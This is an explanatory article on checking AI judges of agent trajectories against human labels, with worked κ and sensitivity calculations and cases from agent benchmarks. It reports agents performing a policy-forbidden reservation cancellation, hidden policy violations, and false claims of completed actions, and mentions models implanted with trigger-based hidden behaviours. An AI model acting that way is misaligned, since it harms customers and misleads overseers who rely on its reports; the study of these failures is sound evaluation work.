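# Human reference labels for validating AI judges of agent behaviour

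## What a judge-validation study measures

Human reference labels are verdicts that people give on the recorded behaviour of AI agents so that researchers can check an automated judge against them. An agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by browsing the web, running code or changing entries in a database. A trajectory is the complete record of one run, including its messages, tool calls and tool results. A judge is a language model, or a panel of them, that reads a trajectory (or only the agent's answer) and returns a verdict such as pass or fail. Many studies of agents base their main findings on a judge's verdicts, and researchers usually justify using the judge by comparing its verdicts with people's on a sample of the same material.

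### A forbidden cancellation

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates two help desks, one for an airline and one for a shop. A language model plays the customer. The agent talks with that customer, looks up and edits records through tools, and has to follow a written policy. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 2,160 such episodes on the successor benchmark, tau2-bench. In one of them, a customer asks the airline's agent to cancel a reservation. The agent should refuse because the policy does not allow the cancellation, but it calls the cancellation tool and the reservation is cancelled. Cao (2026) notes in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* that, according to the airline policy itself, the tools do not check whether a booking qualifies, so the agent is the only safeguard. The conversation ends politely, and Im's judge passes the episode.

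The benchmark's own scoring fails it because the final database differs by one reservation from the correct final state that the designers wrote in advance. One reason to use a judge as well, which Im gives, is that a deployed service has no such answer key. Another is that an agent can reach the correct final state and still break a rule along the way. Yao and colleagues mention an agent that issues exactly the return a customer wants but skips the explicit confirmation that the policy requires; the database is the same either way. In *MM-ToolSandBox*, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026) therefore check the final state and also use a judge to check the trajectory.

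People could read the trajectories instead. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes human judgment as the long-standing reference standard, but also as slow and expensive. Agents make it more expensive. The computer-use trajectories in *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) can run to hundreds of steps, and at each step the evaluator has to decide which of tens of subgoals the agent is pursuing and whether it is making progress. By comparison, Im paid about 88 dollars to generate all 2,160 episodes and have an AI judge read each one twice.

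You et al. write an ordinary judge as ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the item under evaluation, C is whatever context the researcher supplies (a rubric, a policy, a reference answer) and ŷ is the verdict. Apart from its general knowledge, the judge has only x and C. If the trajectory does not show that a file is missing or a record is wrong, the judge cannot find out. Adding context does not always help. In a separate run, Im gave the judge the full airline or retail policy, and it still passed all 11 of the forbidden database changes that human annotators had confirmed in a labelled sample.

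### True status, human label and judge verdict

The judge and the benchmark's scoring agreed on 56.2% of Im's 2,160 episodes. That figure doesn't show which of them was wrong in the remaining cases, so human labels are needed. *Skill Coverage* (2026) follows a procedure that is now fairly standard. Two annotators (people who label by a written rule) independently label a sample, which tests whether the rule gives reproducible answers. The judge then labels the same sample. If its labels match the human ones well enough, the researchers freeze the prompt and run the judge on the full set. In Im's study, Im and a colleague each labelled the same 120 episodes without seeing any automated verdict.

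Judge validation involves three quantities, two of which studies often conflate. The true status is whether the behaviour occurred, for example whether the agent cancelled a booking that the policy protected. The reference label is what the annotators recorded about it after settling any differences. The judge's verdict is what the model returned. A validation study observes the reference label and the judge's verdict, but never the true status, which the annotators try to record and may get wrong.

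When a paper reports a judge's "accuracy", it is reporting how often the judge agrees with the paper's annotators. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), a study of agents doing one another favours outside the intended workflow, the judge reaches 98% accuracy in classifying what the agent did with a request (carried it out, approved it, refused it or took no action). Two of the authors labelled all 50 tasks in the sample and resolved their disagreements without consulting the judge's labels, which is good practice. The 98% means that the judge chose the same category as those two people in 49 of the 50 cases. It does not measure whether their labels were correct.

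The distinction can change the measured agreement a great deal. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, cites a study in which the same judge agreed with at least one expert at a rate of 0.83 and with the majority of the experts at 0.51. Matching any one of several experts who disagree is easier than matching their majority, and a paper could report either figure as the judge's agreement with experts.

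A mismatch between label and verdict is also hard to interpret. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) had a model check whether 50 existing compliance labels followed from the policy documents supplied with the task. The model found that 28 did. According to the paper, the other 22 could be due to a gap in the policy, a wrong label, or a mistake by the checking model. Counting every mismatch as the judge's error assumes that the policy is complete and the label is right. Errors in the labels can raise or lower a judge's measured accuracy.

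### Agreement, sensitivity, specificity and κ

Suppose a study checks whether the agent broke the policy in each of 200 trajectories. The human reference flags 20 of them. The judge also flags 20, including 12 of the same trajectories.

| | Judge flags | Judge does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human flags | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Human does not flag | 8 | 172 | 180 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

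Percent agreement is the share of items on which the two give the same answer. Here that is (12 + 172) / 200, or 92%.

Prevalence is the share of items in which the behaviour occurs. Going by the human labels it is 20 / 200, or 10%.

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that a rater flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag. Since the true labels are unknown, the study uses the human labels instead. Measured against them, the judge's sensitivity is 12 / 20, or 60%, and its specificity is 172 / 180, or about 96%. The 92% agreement comes almost entirely from the 172 trajectories that neither the humans nor the judge flagged, which may include cases that both missed.

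Cohen's kappa (κ) takes out the agreement that two raters would reach by chance. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, give the usual formula, which Jacob Cohen published in 1960:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement. Pe is the agreement expected if each rater flagged trajectories at random at its own rate. In the example, both raters flag 10% of the time. By chance, they would both flag a trajectory with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and both leave it unflagged with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so Pe is 0.82. Then κ = (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.10 / 0.18, or about 0.56. A κ of 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, so this judge is a little over halfway from chance to perfect.

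A program that never flags anything would agree with the human on all 180 unflagged trajectories, or 90% of the total, which is two points below the judge's agreement. Its specificity would be perfect and its sensitivity zero. Chance agreement would be 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.90, the same as the observed agreement, so κ would be 0. Norman and colleagues found that raw agreement exceeded κ for all 21 judges they tested.

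Im compared four automated evaluators with human labels on whether the agent had complied with the policy. After weighting the sample to represent all the episodes, agreement ranged from 0.595 to 0.672, below the 0.688 that a rule would score by always answering "compliant". On whether the agent had handled the task correctly, Im's basic judge agreed with the annotators in 58.4% of episodes, against 56.8% for a rule that passes everything. The judge passed an episode that the annotators failed in 39.9% of cases, and failed one that they passed in 1.8%. These figures imply a sensitivity to failed tasks of about 8%, a specificity of about 97% and a κ of about 0.05.

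Sensitivity and specificity also show the trade-off between missed violations and false alarms, which κ and percent agreement each reduce to a single number. The strongest judge that Im tried passed 6 of the 11 forbidden database changes. With the policy in its prompt, the same model caught all 11, but it also marked most of the episodes that the annotators had found correct as failures. Which version is preferable depends on how much harm a missed violation does compared with a false alarm, which agreement statistics don't measure.

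κ needs some care of its own. When nearly every item falls in one class, Pe comes close to 1 and a handful of disagreements is enough to wipe κ out. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three domain experts agreed with one another on 92.6% of items, yet their κ was only 0.067, because almost everything they looked at was correct. It would be rash to conclude that the experts were careless. It would be equally rash to take the 92.6% as proof that they could pick out the rare incorrect item.

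A low κ can also reflect a difference in how often two raters give a positive label. *AgentLTL* (2026) compares a rule-based check with a judge on whether the tool results supported the agent's answer in 1,917 traces. The check labelled 20.9% of answers as supported, and the judge labelled 6.4%. They agreed 77.6% of the time, but raters with those two rates would agree about 75% of the time by chance, so κ was 0.09.

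### Consistency is not validity

Researchers sometimes also run a judge twice and offer its consistency as evidence. Measurement theory calls this reliability, which is whether a measure gives the same result under the same conditions, and separates it from validity, which is whether it measures what it is supposed to. The program that never flags anything is perfectly reliable because its verdict never changes. Im's judge gave the same verdict on 98.2% of episodes when it read them a second time, even though it missed nearly all the failed tasks.

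Norman and colleagues give an example from a different setting, in which judges choose the better of two chatbot answers. One small model, Qwen 3 8B, scored 0.992 for consistency across repeated runs. But when the researchers showed it every pair in both orders, the share of its choices that went to a given position was 19 percentage points away from an even split, which means it was consistently favouring one position.

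Like any percent agreement, self-agreement can be high when flags are rare, even if the flags themselves are inconsistent. *CompOrca* (2026), which labels training data for language models rather than agent trajectories, ran a judge over the whole collection five times. Any two passes agreed on 97.9 to 98.6% of rows, but each pass flagged only about 3% of rows as noncompliant. All five passes flagged the same 1.28% of rows, so more than half of the flags from any single pass were missing from at least one other. Even where the first judge was consistent, a second model usually disagreed with it, agreeing on only 19.5% of a sample of the rows flagged in all five passes.

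Agreement between two different judges is somewhat better evidence, since the quirks of a single model can't explain it, but both models may still be making the same mistake. Checking for that requires an outside standard, which for agent behaviour usually means human labels.

### Where a human reference can be weak

The calculations above take the human labels as given, but those labels can fail in several ways. A label's meaning may be unclear even before anyone starts labelling. Cao audited the airline policy behind the cancellation episode and found that 7 of the 50 airline tasks depend on a passage with more than one defensible reading. Passengers with basic economy tickets may upgrade their cabin, and passengers with other tickets may change flights, but the policy does not specify whether someone may upgrade in order to change flights. When the benchmark's maintainers later revised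 the tasks, they set opposite answers for two tasks that depend on this gap. An annotator marked wrong on one of them may therefore have understood the policy correctly.

The annotators may be the wrong people for the task, or too few of them may label each item. For *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark of phone-operating agents, two annotators each labelled a separate half of 100 trajectories. The judge agreed strongly with their labels, matching them on 95.7% of criteria with a κ of 0.89. But because only one person labelled each trajectory, the sample cannot show whether a second person would have agreed with the first.

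A study may have too few items, and the relevant count is often the number of rare cases, not the total. In the worked example, the sensitivity of 60% is based on 20 of the 200 trajectories, so changing the judge's decision on one of those 20 would change the sensitivity by five percentage points. Im's findings on forbidden database changes are based on 11 cases.

The labels may also depend on the judge. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), the model Sonnet 5 proposed the test labels and one human reviewer checked each of them. In a later sample of 100 episodes, a reviewer's judgments matched the labels in 98. The paper still acknowledges that human review does not make the labels independent of Sonnet 5. This seems right, because a reviewer who sees a plausible proposed label may accept it even if they would have chosen a different one on their own. If Sonnet 5 or a closely related model then served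 as the judge, part of its agreement with the "human" labels would reflect Sonnet 5's influence on those labels.

Finally, a paper can have a sound reference but report it in too little detail for anyone else to use. For example, 92% agreement corresponds to a κ of 0.56 if each rater flags a tenth of the trajectories, and 0.84 if each flags half. Without the table of counts, or at least the prevalence, readers cannot tell which κ applies to the paper's judge.

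## Deciding what annotators label and what they see

Before annotators open a trajectory, researchers have to decide what question the reference labels will answer. They must choose whether annotators label what the agent achieved or how it went about it, whether a label covers the whole run or a single step, and whether one verdict per run is enough. They also have to decide what evidence annotators see. The same κ for a judge can mean quite different things in two studies that make these choices differently.

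### Outcome, process and single verdicts

An outcome label records the result of the agent's actions, such as whether the right reservation was cancelled. A process label records how the agent reached that result, including any rules it broke. Im cites a finding by Rabinovich and colleagues that, on the same airline tasks, 8 to 17% of the calls that changed the database were hidden policy violations even though the final database was correct. Annotators who label only outcomes would pass those runs, which is acceptable in a paper about success rates but not in one about rule-breaking.

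A single pass-or-fail verdict also combines different kinds of failure that a researcher may want to separate. Im's labelling guide gives the example of an agent that confirms the right change with the customer and then applies it to the wrong item. The agent fails the task and makes the wrong change to the database, but it follows the policy.

Ma and colleagues asked annotators only whether the agent had completed the task. Their judge scores five criteria: whether the agent completed the task, got the details right, used its tools validly, avoided side effects and reported accurate information. A trajectory passes only if it meets all five. In 100 trajectories, the judge failed 12 that most annotators passed, and passed 2 that most of them failed. The judge is therefore stricter than the annotators, but these counts don't show which criterion makes it so.

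### Three labels for each episode

Im generated the 2,160 episodes from 90 tasks, using two agent models and four settings of a safeguard, with three repetitions of each combination. The 120 episodes in the human reference are a stratified sample. The colleague who labelled them alongside Im was a product manager at the same company who had no part in designing the study. Each of the two gave every episode three yes-or-no labels:

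- Task correctness: the agent handled a legitimate request correctly, or properly refused or redirected an illegitimate one.
- Policy compliance: the agent did not violate the airline's or shop's written policy.
- Correctness of the database change: the agent made a change when one was due and held back when it was not.

The two annotators agreed much better on some labels than on others.

| Label | Raw agreement | κ |
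|---|---|---|
| Task correctness | 0.842 | 0.686 |
| Database change | 0.750 | 0.477 |
| Policy compliance, first round | 0.650 | 0.317 |
| Policy compliance, second round | 0.742 | 0.306 |

After the first round, the annotators met once to discuss policy compliance, as the study's procedure had specified in advance. They agreed to judge it by the state at the end of the conversation, so an agent that corrected its own mistake would count as compliant. They then relabelled all 120 episodes independently.

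The new criterion raised raw agreement by nine points, but κ did not rise. Both annotators now answered "compliant" more often, which raised the agreement expected by chance from about 0.49 to about 0.63. Im's published figures fit only one split of the second-round labels, in which one annotator marked 20 episodes as violations, the other marked 37, and only 13 were marked by both. The new criterion therefore did little to help the annotators pick out the same violations.

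It also changed what the label measures. Read literally, the new criterion would pass the agent that skips the required confirmation in Yao and colleagues' example. Narrowing a definition until annotators agree can be sensible, but the label then covers less than its name suggests.

Across the three labels, the annotators disagreed on 80 of 360 decisions and adjudicated these by discussing the evidence together. The final reference contains 37 policy violations. If the discussion did not change labels the annotators had already agreed on, only one annotator had originally seen a violation in 24 of those 37 episodes.

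Im therefore repeated the comparison using only the 280 labels on which the annotators had independently agreed. The main findings on task correctness and the database change held up. The ranking of the evaluators on policy compliance changed, and Im makes no claim about which of them is best. That seems the right decision, since only 13 of the 89 agreed policy labels are violations.

### How the choice of label changes the ranking

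Im compared four automated evaluators with these labels: the basic judge, the same judge with the policy in its prompt, the benchmark's own scoring, and what Im calls the boundary evaluator. The boundary evaluator checks whether the task called for a change to the database and whether the agent made one, without using a model. The table gives each evaluator's weighted agreement with the human labels and the score for always answering "yes".

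| Evaluator | Task correctness | Policy compliance | Database change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scoring | 0.818 | 0.653 | 0.758 |
| Boundary evaluator | 0.766 | 0.595 | 0.708 |
| Judge with policy | 0.622 | 0.671 | 0.600 |
| Basic judge | 0.584 | 0.672 | 0.575 |
| Always "yes" | 0.568 | 0.688 | 0.556 |

On task correctness and the database change, the benchmark's scoring ranks first and the basic judge ranks last. On policy compliance, the basic judge scores nominally highest of the four evaluators, but none of the differences is statistically significant and all four score below the rule of always answering "yes". A study that collected only policy labels would therefore have missed the 23-percentage-point gap between the benchmark's scoring and the basic judge on task correctness.

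The evaluators' poor results on policy compliance could mean that they are bad at detecting violations, or that they are good at it but the labels are too unreliable to show this. With a κ of about 0.3 between the annotators, it is hard to say which.

The evidence on the 11 forbidden database changes is firmer. In these episodes the agent changed the database when the benchmark expected no change, and the annotators labelled the change as wrong. The basic judge, built on the small model GPT-4.1 mini, passed all 11, and the larger GPT-4.1 passed 9 without the policy and 10 with it. The strongest judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, caught all 11 only when it had the policy, but it then also failed 40 of the 55 episodes that the annotators had marked correct on all three labels. The annotators had independently agreed on 10 of the 11 forbidden changes, so adjudication doesn't explain the basic judge's misses.

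The boundary evaluator caught all 11, but Im counts an episode as one of the 11 only if the agent made an unexpected change, which is exactly what this evaluator flags. Its record on the database label as a whole is a fairer test. The annotators marked 53 episodes as wrong on that label, and the boundary evaluator caught 24. In 25 of the 29 it missed, the agent was supposed to make a change and did, but with the wrong content or at the wrong time. So even a fairly narrow label can cover several kinds of failure, and an evaluator may be good at detecting only one of them.

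### Labelling every step

A label for a whole run doesn't show where the run went wrong. If one agent fails at the first stage of a long task and another at the ninth, neither produces the final file and both score zero. In *OSWorld-Pro*, annotators therefore label each step of a computer-use trajectory. They record which subgoal the step is aimed at and whether that subgoal is feasible. If it is, they also record whether the step makes progress towards the subgoal and whether the step completes it.

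Step labels take a long time to produce. The 305 tasks have 67,264 labels, and a single task took an annotator between 5 and 20 hours. The labels also depend on a list of subgoals, which a language model drafted and people checked and corrected. The researchers left out tasks whose subgoals did not have to be done in order. Step labels would be harder to define for a task that an agent can complete in several quite different ways.

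A second person, the reviewer, labelled each trajectory before seeing the annotator's work, so comparing their labels measures human–human agreement. The next table shows this agreement alongside the scores that people and the best judge configuration (GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting) achieved against the final labels. The scores are macro-F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms for each possible answer, then averages across answers so that rare ones count as much as common ones.

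| What the label records | κ between two people | People, macro-F1 | Judge, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgoal targeted | 0.987 | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Subgoal feasible | 0.847 | 91.6 | 61.9 |
| Step makes progress | 0.869 | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Subgoal completed | 0.940 | 97.6 | 94.3 |

The judge is close to human performance at identifying what the agent was trying to do and whether it finished, but much worse at judging feasibility and progress. When the researchers used its labels to calculate the share of subgoals completed in each task, the result was off by 7 percentage points on average, compared with 4 for people. A study could reasonably rely on this judge if it reports only subgoals completed, but not if it examines how agents behave when a subgoal is impossible. The judge labelled only 5.1% of subgoals infeasible, compared with 15.3% in the human labels.

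Some of the difficulty comes from the questions annotators are asked. *OSWorld-Pro* gives the example of a subgoal that can look infeasible until the agent finds an option hidden in an unopened submenu. An annotator who reads the whole trajectory knows that the option turns up later, but the agent did not know this at the earlier step. A rule for labelling steps should therefore specify whether annotators may use hindsight. It should also cover mixed cases, such as a step that adds the required function to a program but introduces a bug.

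### What evidence annotators should see

One approach is to give annotators exactly what the judge gets. Ma and colleagues gave three annotators the judge's instructions, the criteria for completing the task and the differences between the actual and expected state of the database, so that differences in information wouldn't affect the agreement they measured. The annotators' average pairwise κ was 0.782. The judge agreed with their majority verdict on 86% of trajectories, with a κ of 0.709. The disagreements between judge and annotators therefore come from how they interpreted the evidence.

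This design can't reveal errors that neither the judge nor the annotators have the evidence to detect. Suppose an agent sends a message to an outdated address, and nothing in the record shows that the address is outdated. The judge and the annotators both pass the run, and the study counts this as agreement. A mistake in the expected database state could also mislead both the judge and the annotators. Ma and colleagues reduced that risk with a separate check before the experiments. Reviewers went through 300 draft scenarios, corrected about 50 and removed 42.

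The other approach is to give annotators more information than the judge. Im's annotators had the policy, the full transcript and a list of every call that changed the database, with its result. The basic judge had no policy, saw only the first 600 characters of each tool result, and did not see the middle of any transcript longer than 12,000 characters. This is a better test of validity because the annotators could see more of what happened. However, when the judge makes an error, it may have lacked the evidence or misjudged evidence it had.

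Im separated these by changing what the judge saw. Of the 120 labelled transcripts, 57 had been over the limit. When the basic judge read them all in full, its verdict changed in only 8 episodes and its weighted agreement with the labels rose by at most 0.02. It still passed 10 of the 11 forbidden changes. Adding the policy had also made little difference. Missing evidence therefore explains few of this judge's errors.

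If a judge is meant to replace a careful human reader, the best design is probably to give annotators everything such a reader would want, then run the judge once on its usual input and once on what the annotators saw. If the goal is only to test whether a model applies a rubric as people do, it is enough to give the judge and the annotators the same input.

Whether to show annotators the answer key is a separate decision. Im hid the benchmark's correct answers from the annotators, so their labels could test the benchmark's scoring as well as the judge. Ma and colleagues' annotators worked from discrepancies with the expected database, so their labels can't independently check whether that database was correct.

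Annotators also need complete records. One safeguard in Im's experiment used a model to check each database change before it went through, but the model received only the first 800 characters of each message. In one retail episode, a customer's order was still pending and the agent could legitimately change it. The order's status came at character 950 of a tool result, so the model never received it. The model rejected the change five times, mostly on the grounds that nothing confirmed the status.

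Im found the same kind of defect in the material prepared for the annotators and fixed it before labelling began. Otherwise, two careful annotators could have made the same mistake and agreed perfectly, so agreement statistics would not have revealed the defect. Someone has to compare the annotators' material with the raw logs, especially where tool results are long. In the retail episodes, 59% of tool results were longer than 800 characters.

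### Blinding

Annotators should give their labels before they see the judge's verdict. Ma and colleagues hid the verdict from the three people who labelled the 100 trajectories, but the reviewers who checked the draft scenarios saw it. Showing reviewers the verdict is reasonable when the aim is to find broken scenarios, but their decisions could not then serve as independent reference labels for the judge.

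If a study compares models or methods, annotators should also not know which one produced a trajectory. Someone who expects one agent to be better may give it the benefit of the doubt. Im therefore withheld the agent's model and the safeguard setting from annotators. The transcripts didn't show the drafts that a safeguard had rejected, and this helped hide the setting.

Removing names is not always enough. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) studies models with implanted behaviours, such as replying in French whenever a certain string appears in the prompt. It compares SAR, its own add-on for making a model describe its hidden behaviour, with an earlier one called IA. Language models judged whether the descriptions were right, and human and AI raters then checked those judgments without knowing the verdict or which add-on was used.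 The descriptions are short texts rather than agent trajectories, but they raise the same labelling problems.

However, the two methods have recognisable styles. The IA descriptions that Kutsyk and Zieliński quote tend to begin with "I will", while SAR's contain phrases such as "I tend to" and "I can start to", which also appear in the prompts used to train it. The first author was one of the raters and could probably have guessed the source of many responses. Raters who had not worked on either method would have found this harder, which is a reason to report their results separately, as the paper does.

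A model can also influence labels by helping to write the labelling guide. Im discloses that Claude wrote the first draft of the guide. The judges in that study were OpenAI models, so no judge drafted its own guide, but other studies should also disclose whether a model helped write theirs.

### Human labels and programmatic references

When a task has a known correct answer, a program can supply the reference instead of people. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tests judges on 3,808 tasks in which a model has to plan a sequence of tool calls. A program compares each plan with the expected sequence and gives it four scores between 0 and 1, and the researchers measure how closely a judge reproduces those scores. They chose a program because a language model's reliability would also need checking, and because people could not have labelled the study's 321,648 evaluations.

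To illustrate what the program measures, suppose the expected plan is to look up a customer, open a ticket and notify the technician, and the model does all this correctly but adds a harmless search at the start.

| Score | How the program calculates it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Query coverage | Expected tools that appear in the plan | 3/3 = 1 |
| Tool selection | 1 minus missing and extra tools, divided by expected tools | 1 − 1/3 = 0.67 |
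| Parameter structure | Average over the calls made; an unexpected tool scores 0 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Sequence accuracy | Expected positions with the right tool | 0/3 = 0 |

The extra search pushes every later call out of position, so the sequence score is zero, even though a person might well accept the plan. The program can also score a plan too high, because it checks the argument names in each call but not their values. A plan that opens the ticket for the wrong customer can still score 1 on parameter structure.

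Verma and colleagues checked the program against people on 120 of the hardest tasks, and the two agreed on 92.7% of the individual scores. Even so, the best judge depended on which reference was used. QwQ-32B came closest to the program when the judges could see the expected sequence, while GPT-OSS-120B came closest to the people. Part of the difference may come from the samples, since the people labelled only hard tasks. But copying the program's quirks also raises a judge's agreement with the program and lowers its agreement with people, and when the leading judges are close, a small difference between references can change which one ranks first.

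Im's results show a similar limit. The benchmark's scoring is also a program, and it matched the human labels well on task correctness (0.818) but poorly on policy compliance (0.653). A programmatic reference is cheap and gives the same answer every time. It can replace human labels once people have confirmed, separately for each property, that it measures that property.

### Validating the label behind the headline figure

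Many judges combine several decisions into the figure that a paper reports. Kutsyk and Zieliński used one judge to decide whether a description matched the model's hidden behaviour. A second sorted the failed descriptions into types, including "hallucinated" ones that named a specific but wrong behaviour. A third sorted the successful ones into broad descriptions of the behaviour and narrow ones that only repeated training examples. They argue that checking each decision separately is not enough, because most decisions could be correct even if they are combined incorrectly. So they had four people and two AI models rate samples of the final labels, then recalculated the headline figures from those ratings.

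By the judge's labels, the rate of hallucinated descriptions was 0.59 for IA and 0.29 for SAR, a factor of 2.0. By all the raters' labels, the rates were 0.59 and 0.35, a factor of about 1.7. With only the three unpaid volunteers' labels, the factor was about 1.3. SAR's rate was lower in all three cases, but the size of the difference was less certain.

The judge's count of broad descriptions agreed much less with the raters' labels. For one implanted behaviour, giving false answers, the judge classed 420 of SAR's 500 responses as broad, while the raters' labels suggest a figure between 110 and 150.

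The raters' answer options helped explain the drop. Besides "broad" and "narrow", raters could answer that a response did not describe the hidden behaviour at all, and they did so in 23% of their ratings. All of those responses had already passed the first judge. If the raters had been limited to "broad" and "narrow", as the third judge was, they could not have recorded the first judge's mistakes.

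Kutsyk and Zieliński validated their judge on single responses, but their main metric counts a prompt as a success if any of five responses matches the hidden behaviour. This any-of-five rule increases the false positive rate. If a judge wrongly accepts 5% of incorrect responses, and its errors are independent, it will count 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, of the prompts with no correct response as successes. Requiring every criterion to pass increases the false negative rate instead. If a judge correctly recognises each of five satisfied criteria 95% of the time, again with independent errors, it will pass only about 77% of fully successful runs.

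Ma and colleagues avoided this problem for their main result because their annotators gave the same kind of pass-or-fail verdict that is used to calculate the success rate. The judge passed 34 of the 100 trajectories and the annotators passed 44 by majority vote, so the reported success rates are probably too low.

That validation does not cover the study's other judge, which assesses whether the simulated customer behaved plausibly. One annotator labelled the same 100 trajectories for plausibility and found 10 failures, of which the judge caught 4. The annotator and the judge agreed on 77% of trajectories, but κ was only 0.142.

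## Choosing annotators and combining their labels

After fixing the question and the evidence, researchers have to decide who labels which trajectories and how to combine several people's answers into one reference label. Reading trajectories is slow, so many studies save money by having only one person read each of them. But researchers can't measure human–human agreement unless two people label the same items independently. Without that measurement, they can't tell whether a mismatch between judge and label comes from the judge's error or one annotator's habit.

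| Design | What it can estimate | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator | How often the judge matches that person | Whether anyone else would give the same labels |
| Several annotators, each with a separate share | How often the judge matches a group of people on average | Human–human agreement, and whether the annotators differ or only their trajectories do |
| One annotator per item, plus a small shared subset | The same, plus a rough figure for human–human agreement | Which labels outside the subset a second person would dispute |
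| Two annotators on every item, with adjudication | Human–human agreement on the whole sample | Whether the adjudicated labels are better than the first ones |
| Three or more annotators on every item, with a majority vote | The same, plus how contested each item is | Errors that most of the annotators share |

### One label per trajectory

*iPrefBench*, the phone-agent benchmark, had two annotators label 50 trajectories each and reports that its judge matched them on task success in 97% of cases (κ = 0.94). The 97% pools both annotators, so it would be the same if the judge had matched one on every trajectory and the other on 94%. The researchers also ran a second judge from a different company, which agreed with the first on 96.4% of task verdicts across all the agents' trajectories. This suggests that the results don't depend on the choice of judge model, but it can't replace labels from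 a second person.

Using one annotator per trajectory is easier to defend in *iPrefBench* than in a study of policy compliance, because its criteria are specific and each has an intended answer. One criterion, for example, is whether the agent booked the right restaurant for the right number of people. Two careful people would probably agree on most of these criteria. The researchers could have tested this with little extra work by having each annotator also label ten of the other's trajectories.

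In *iOSWorld*, Jang, Woodside and colleagues (2026) divided 128 trajectories of another phone agent among four annotators. They report each annotator's agreement with the judge separately, which is more informative than a pooled figure. The disagreement counts below are calculated from their published percentages.

| Annotator | Trajectories | Disagreements with the judge | κ, whole task | κ, single criteria |
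|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 47 | 8 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| B | 28 | 2 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| C | 27 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| D | 26 | 3 | 0.77 | 0.69 |

Annotator A agrees least with the judge on whole tasks but most on single criteria. Jang and colleagues suggest that A's disagreements come from trajectories that meet most but not all of the criteria. That may be right, but A could also have used a different standard or received harder trajectories, or the pattern could be due to chance. Even between A and C, the two annotators furthest apart, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in seven.

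The type of task also matters. On single-app tasks, the judge's only errors were passing three trajectories that the annotators failed. On multi-app tasks, its only errors were failing five that the annotators passed. An annotator who received mostly multi-app tasks would therefore look lenient next to the judge, and one who received mostly single-app tasks would look strict, even if both applied the same standard. Assigning trajectories at random within each type of task makes this less likely, but two annotators' standards can be compared directly only on trajectories that both have labelled.

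Jang and colleagues later collected labels on 32 trajectories from each of two other agents, again with one annotator per trajectory. The judge's κ was 0.49 for one agent and 0.60 for the other, compared with 0.77 in the original set. They attribute the lower value partly to the smaller sample and partly to the lack of the calibration that the original annotators had received. A small sample makes κ less precise but doesn't systematically lower it. Both the missing calibration and the change of agent could lower it, but the study's design can't separate their effects.

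A second annotator's labels would be most useful on criteria that need interpretation. The judge never disagreed with the annotators about whether the agent had tapped or selected something, but it disagreed on about 15% of criteria that concerned the agent's report or answer. Jang and colleagues note that these criteria also leave people the most room for interpretation. If two people disagreed on them just as often, the judge would be doing about as well as another annotator, but if they almost always agreed, most of the mismatches would be the judge's mistakes.

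### Adding a small overlap

A compromise is to have two people label a small shared subset and one person label each remaining item. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello, 2025) used this design to check whether YouTube videos cited by Gemini 2.5 Pro supported the model's claims. Two annotators labelled the same 49 claims and agreed on 43 (87.8%), which the researchers considered enough to continue with one annotator per claim. The items were claims rather than agent trajectories, but the design applies directly to trajectories too.

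With so few claims, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 75% to 95%. A single label per claim would be fairly safe at 95%, but at 75% the annotators would disagree with each other more often than any of the three judges disagreed with either of them.

The first annotator then labelled 53 more claims, for a total of 102, and the second labelled a separate set of 101. The judges agreed less with the first annotator than with the second.

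| Agreement with | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 90.2% | 82.4% | 80.4% |
| Annotator 2 | 95.0% | 94.1% | 90.1% |

A gap as wide as GPT-5.2's would arise by chance only about 1% of the time, so either the annotators' standards or their claims probably differed. GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that the first annotator accepted, which Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello attribute to the model being stricter about overstatement. But that strictness alone can't explain the gap, because GPT-5.2 used the same instructions on the second annotator's claims and raised only five false alarms there.

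The 49 claims that both annotators labelled could help to answer this question. Scoring each judge against each annotator on those claims alone would hold the claims constant. The published comparison counts them only towards the first annotator. An overlap is worth using for this comparison as well as for measuring human–human agreement. It also helps to spread the shared items through the labelling period, because an overlap only at the start can't show whether the annotators' standards diverge later.

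### Several labels on every item

Labelling every item twice costs more, but it makes the judge's errors much easier to interpret. *Empty Commitments* (2026) examines agents that promise actions they can't carry out. Two annotators worked independently from a written protocol and reached a κ of 0.94 on the outcome of a reply and 1.00 on whether the agent had falsely claimed to have done something. In a sample where half the replies were failures, the annotators confirmed only 69% of those that the study's automated checker flagged as failures.

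The checker's typical mistake was to label a reply an empty promise when the annotators read it as a deferral or a clarifying question. Two people could tell these outcomes apart almost perfectly, so the categories are clear enough and the errors come from the checker. We can't draw the same conclusion from Im's policy labels, because annotators agreed poorly on them.

In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) collected labels on 931 trajectories from phone agents. Two to four of their nine annotators labelled each trajectory, and pairs agreed 88.4% of the time. Successes and failures were roughly balanced, so this corresponds to a κ of about 0.77. Annotators who disagreed discussed the trajectory and settled on a final label.

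The best judge matched the final labels, which people reached after discussion, on 90.9% of trajectories. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 88.4% agreement between different people's first labels, so it doesn't show that the judge is more accurate than a person.

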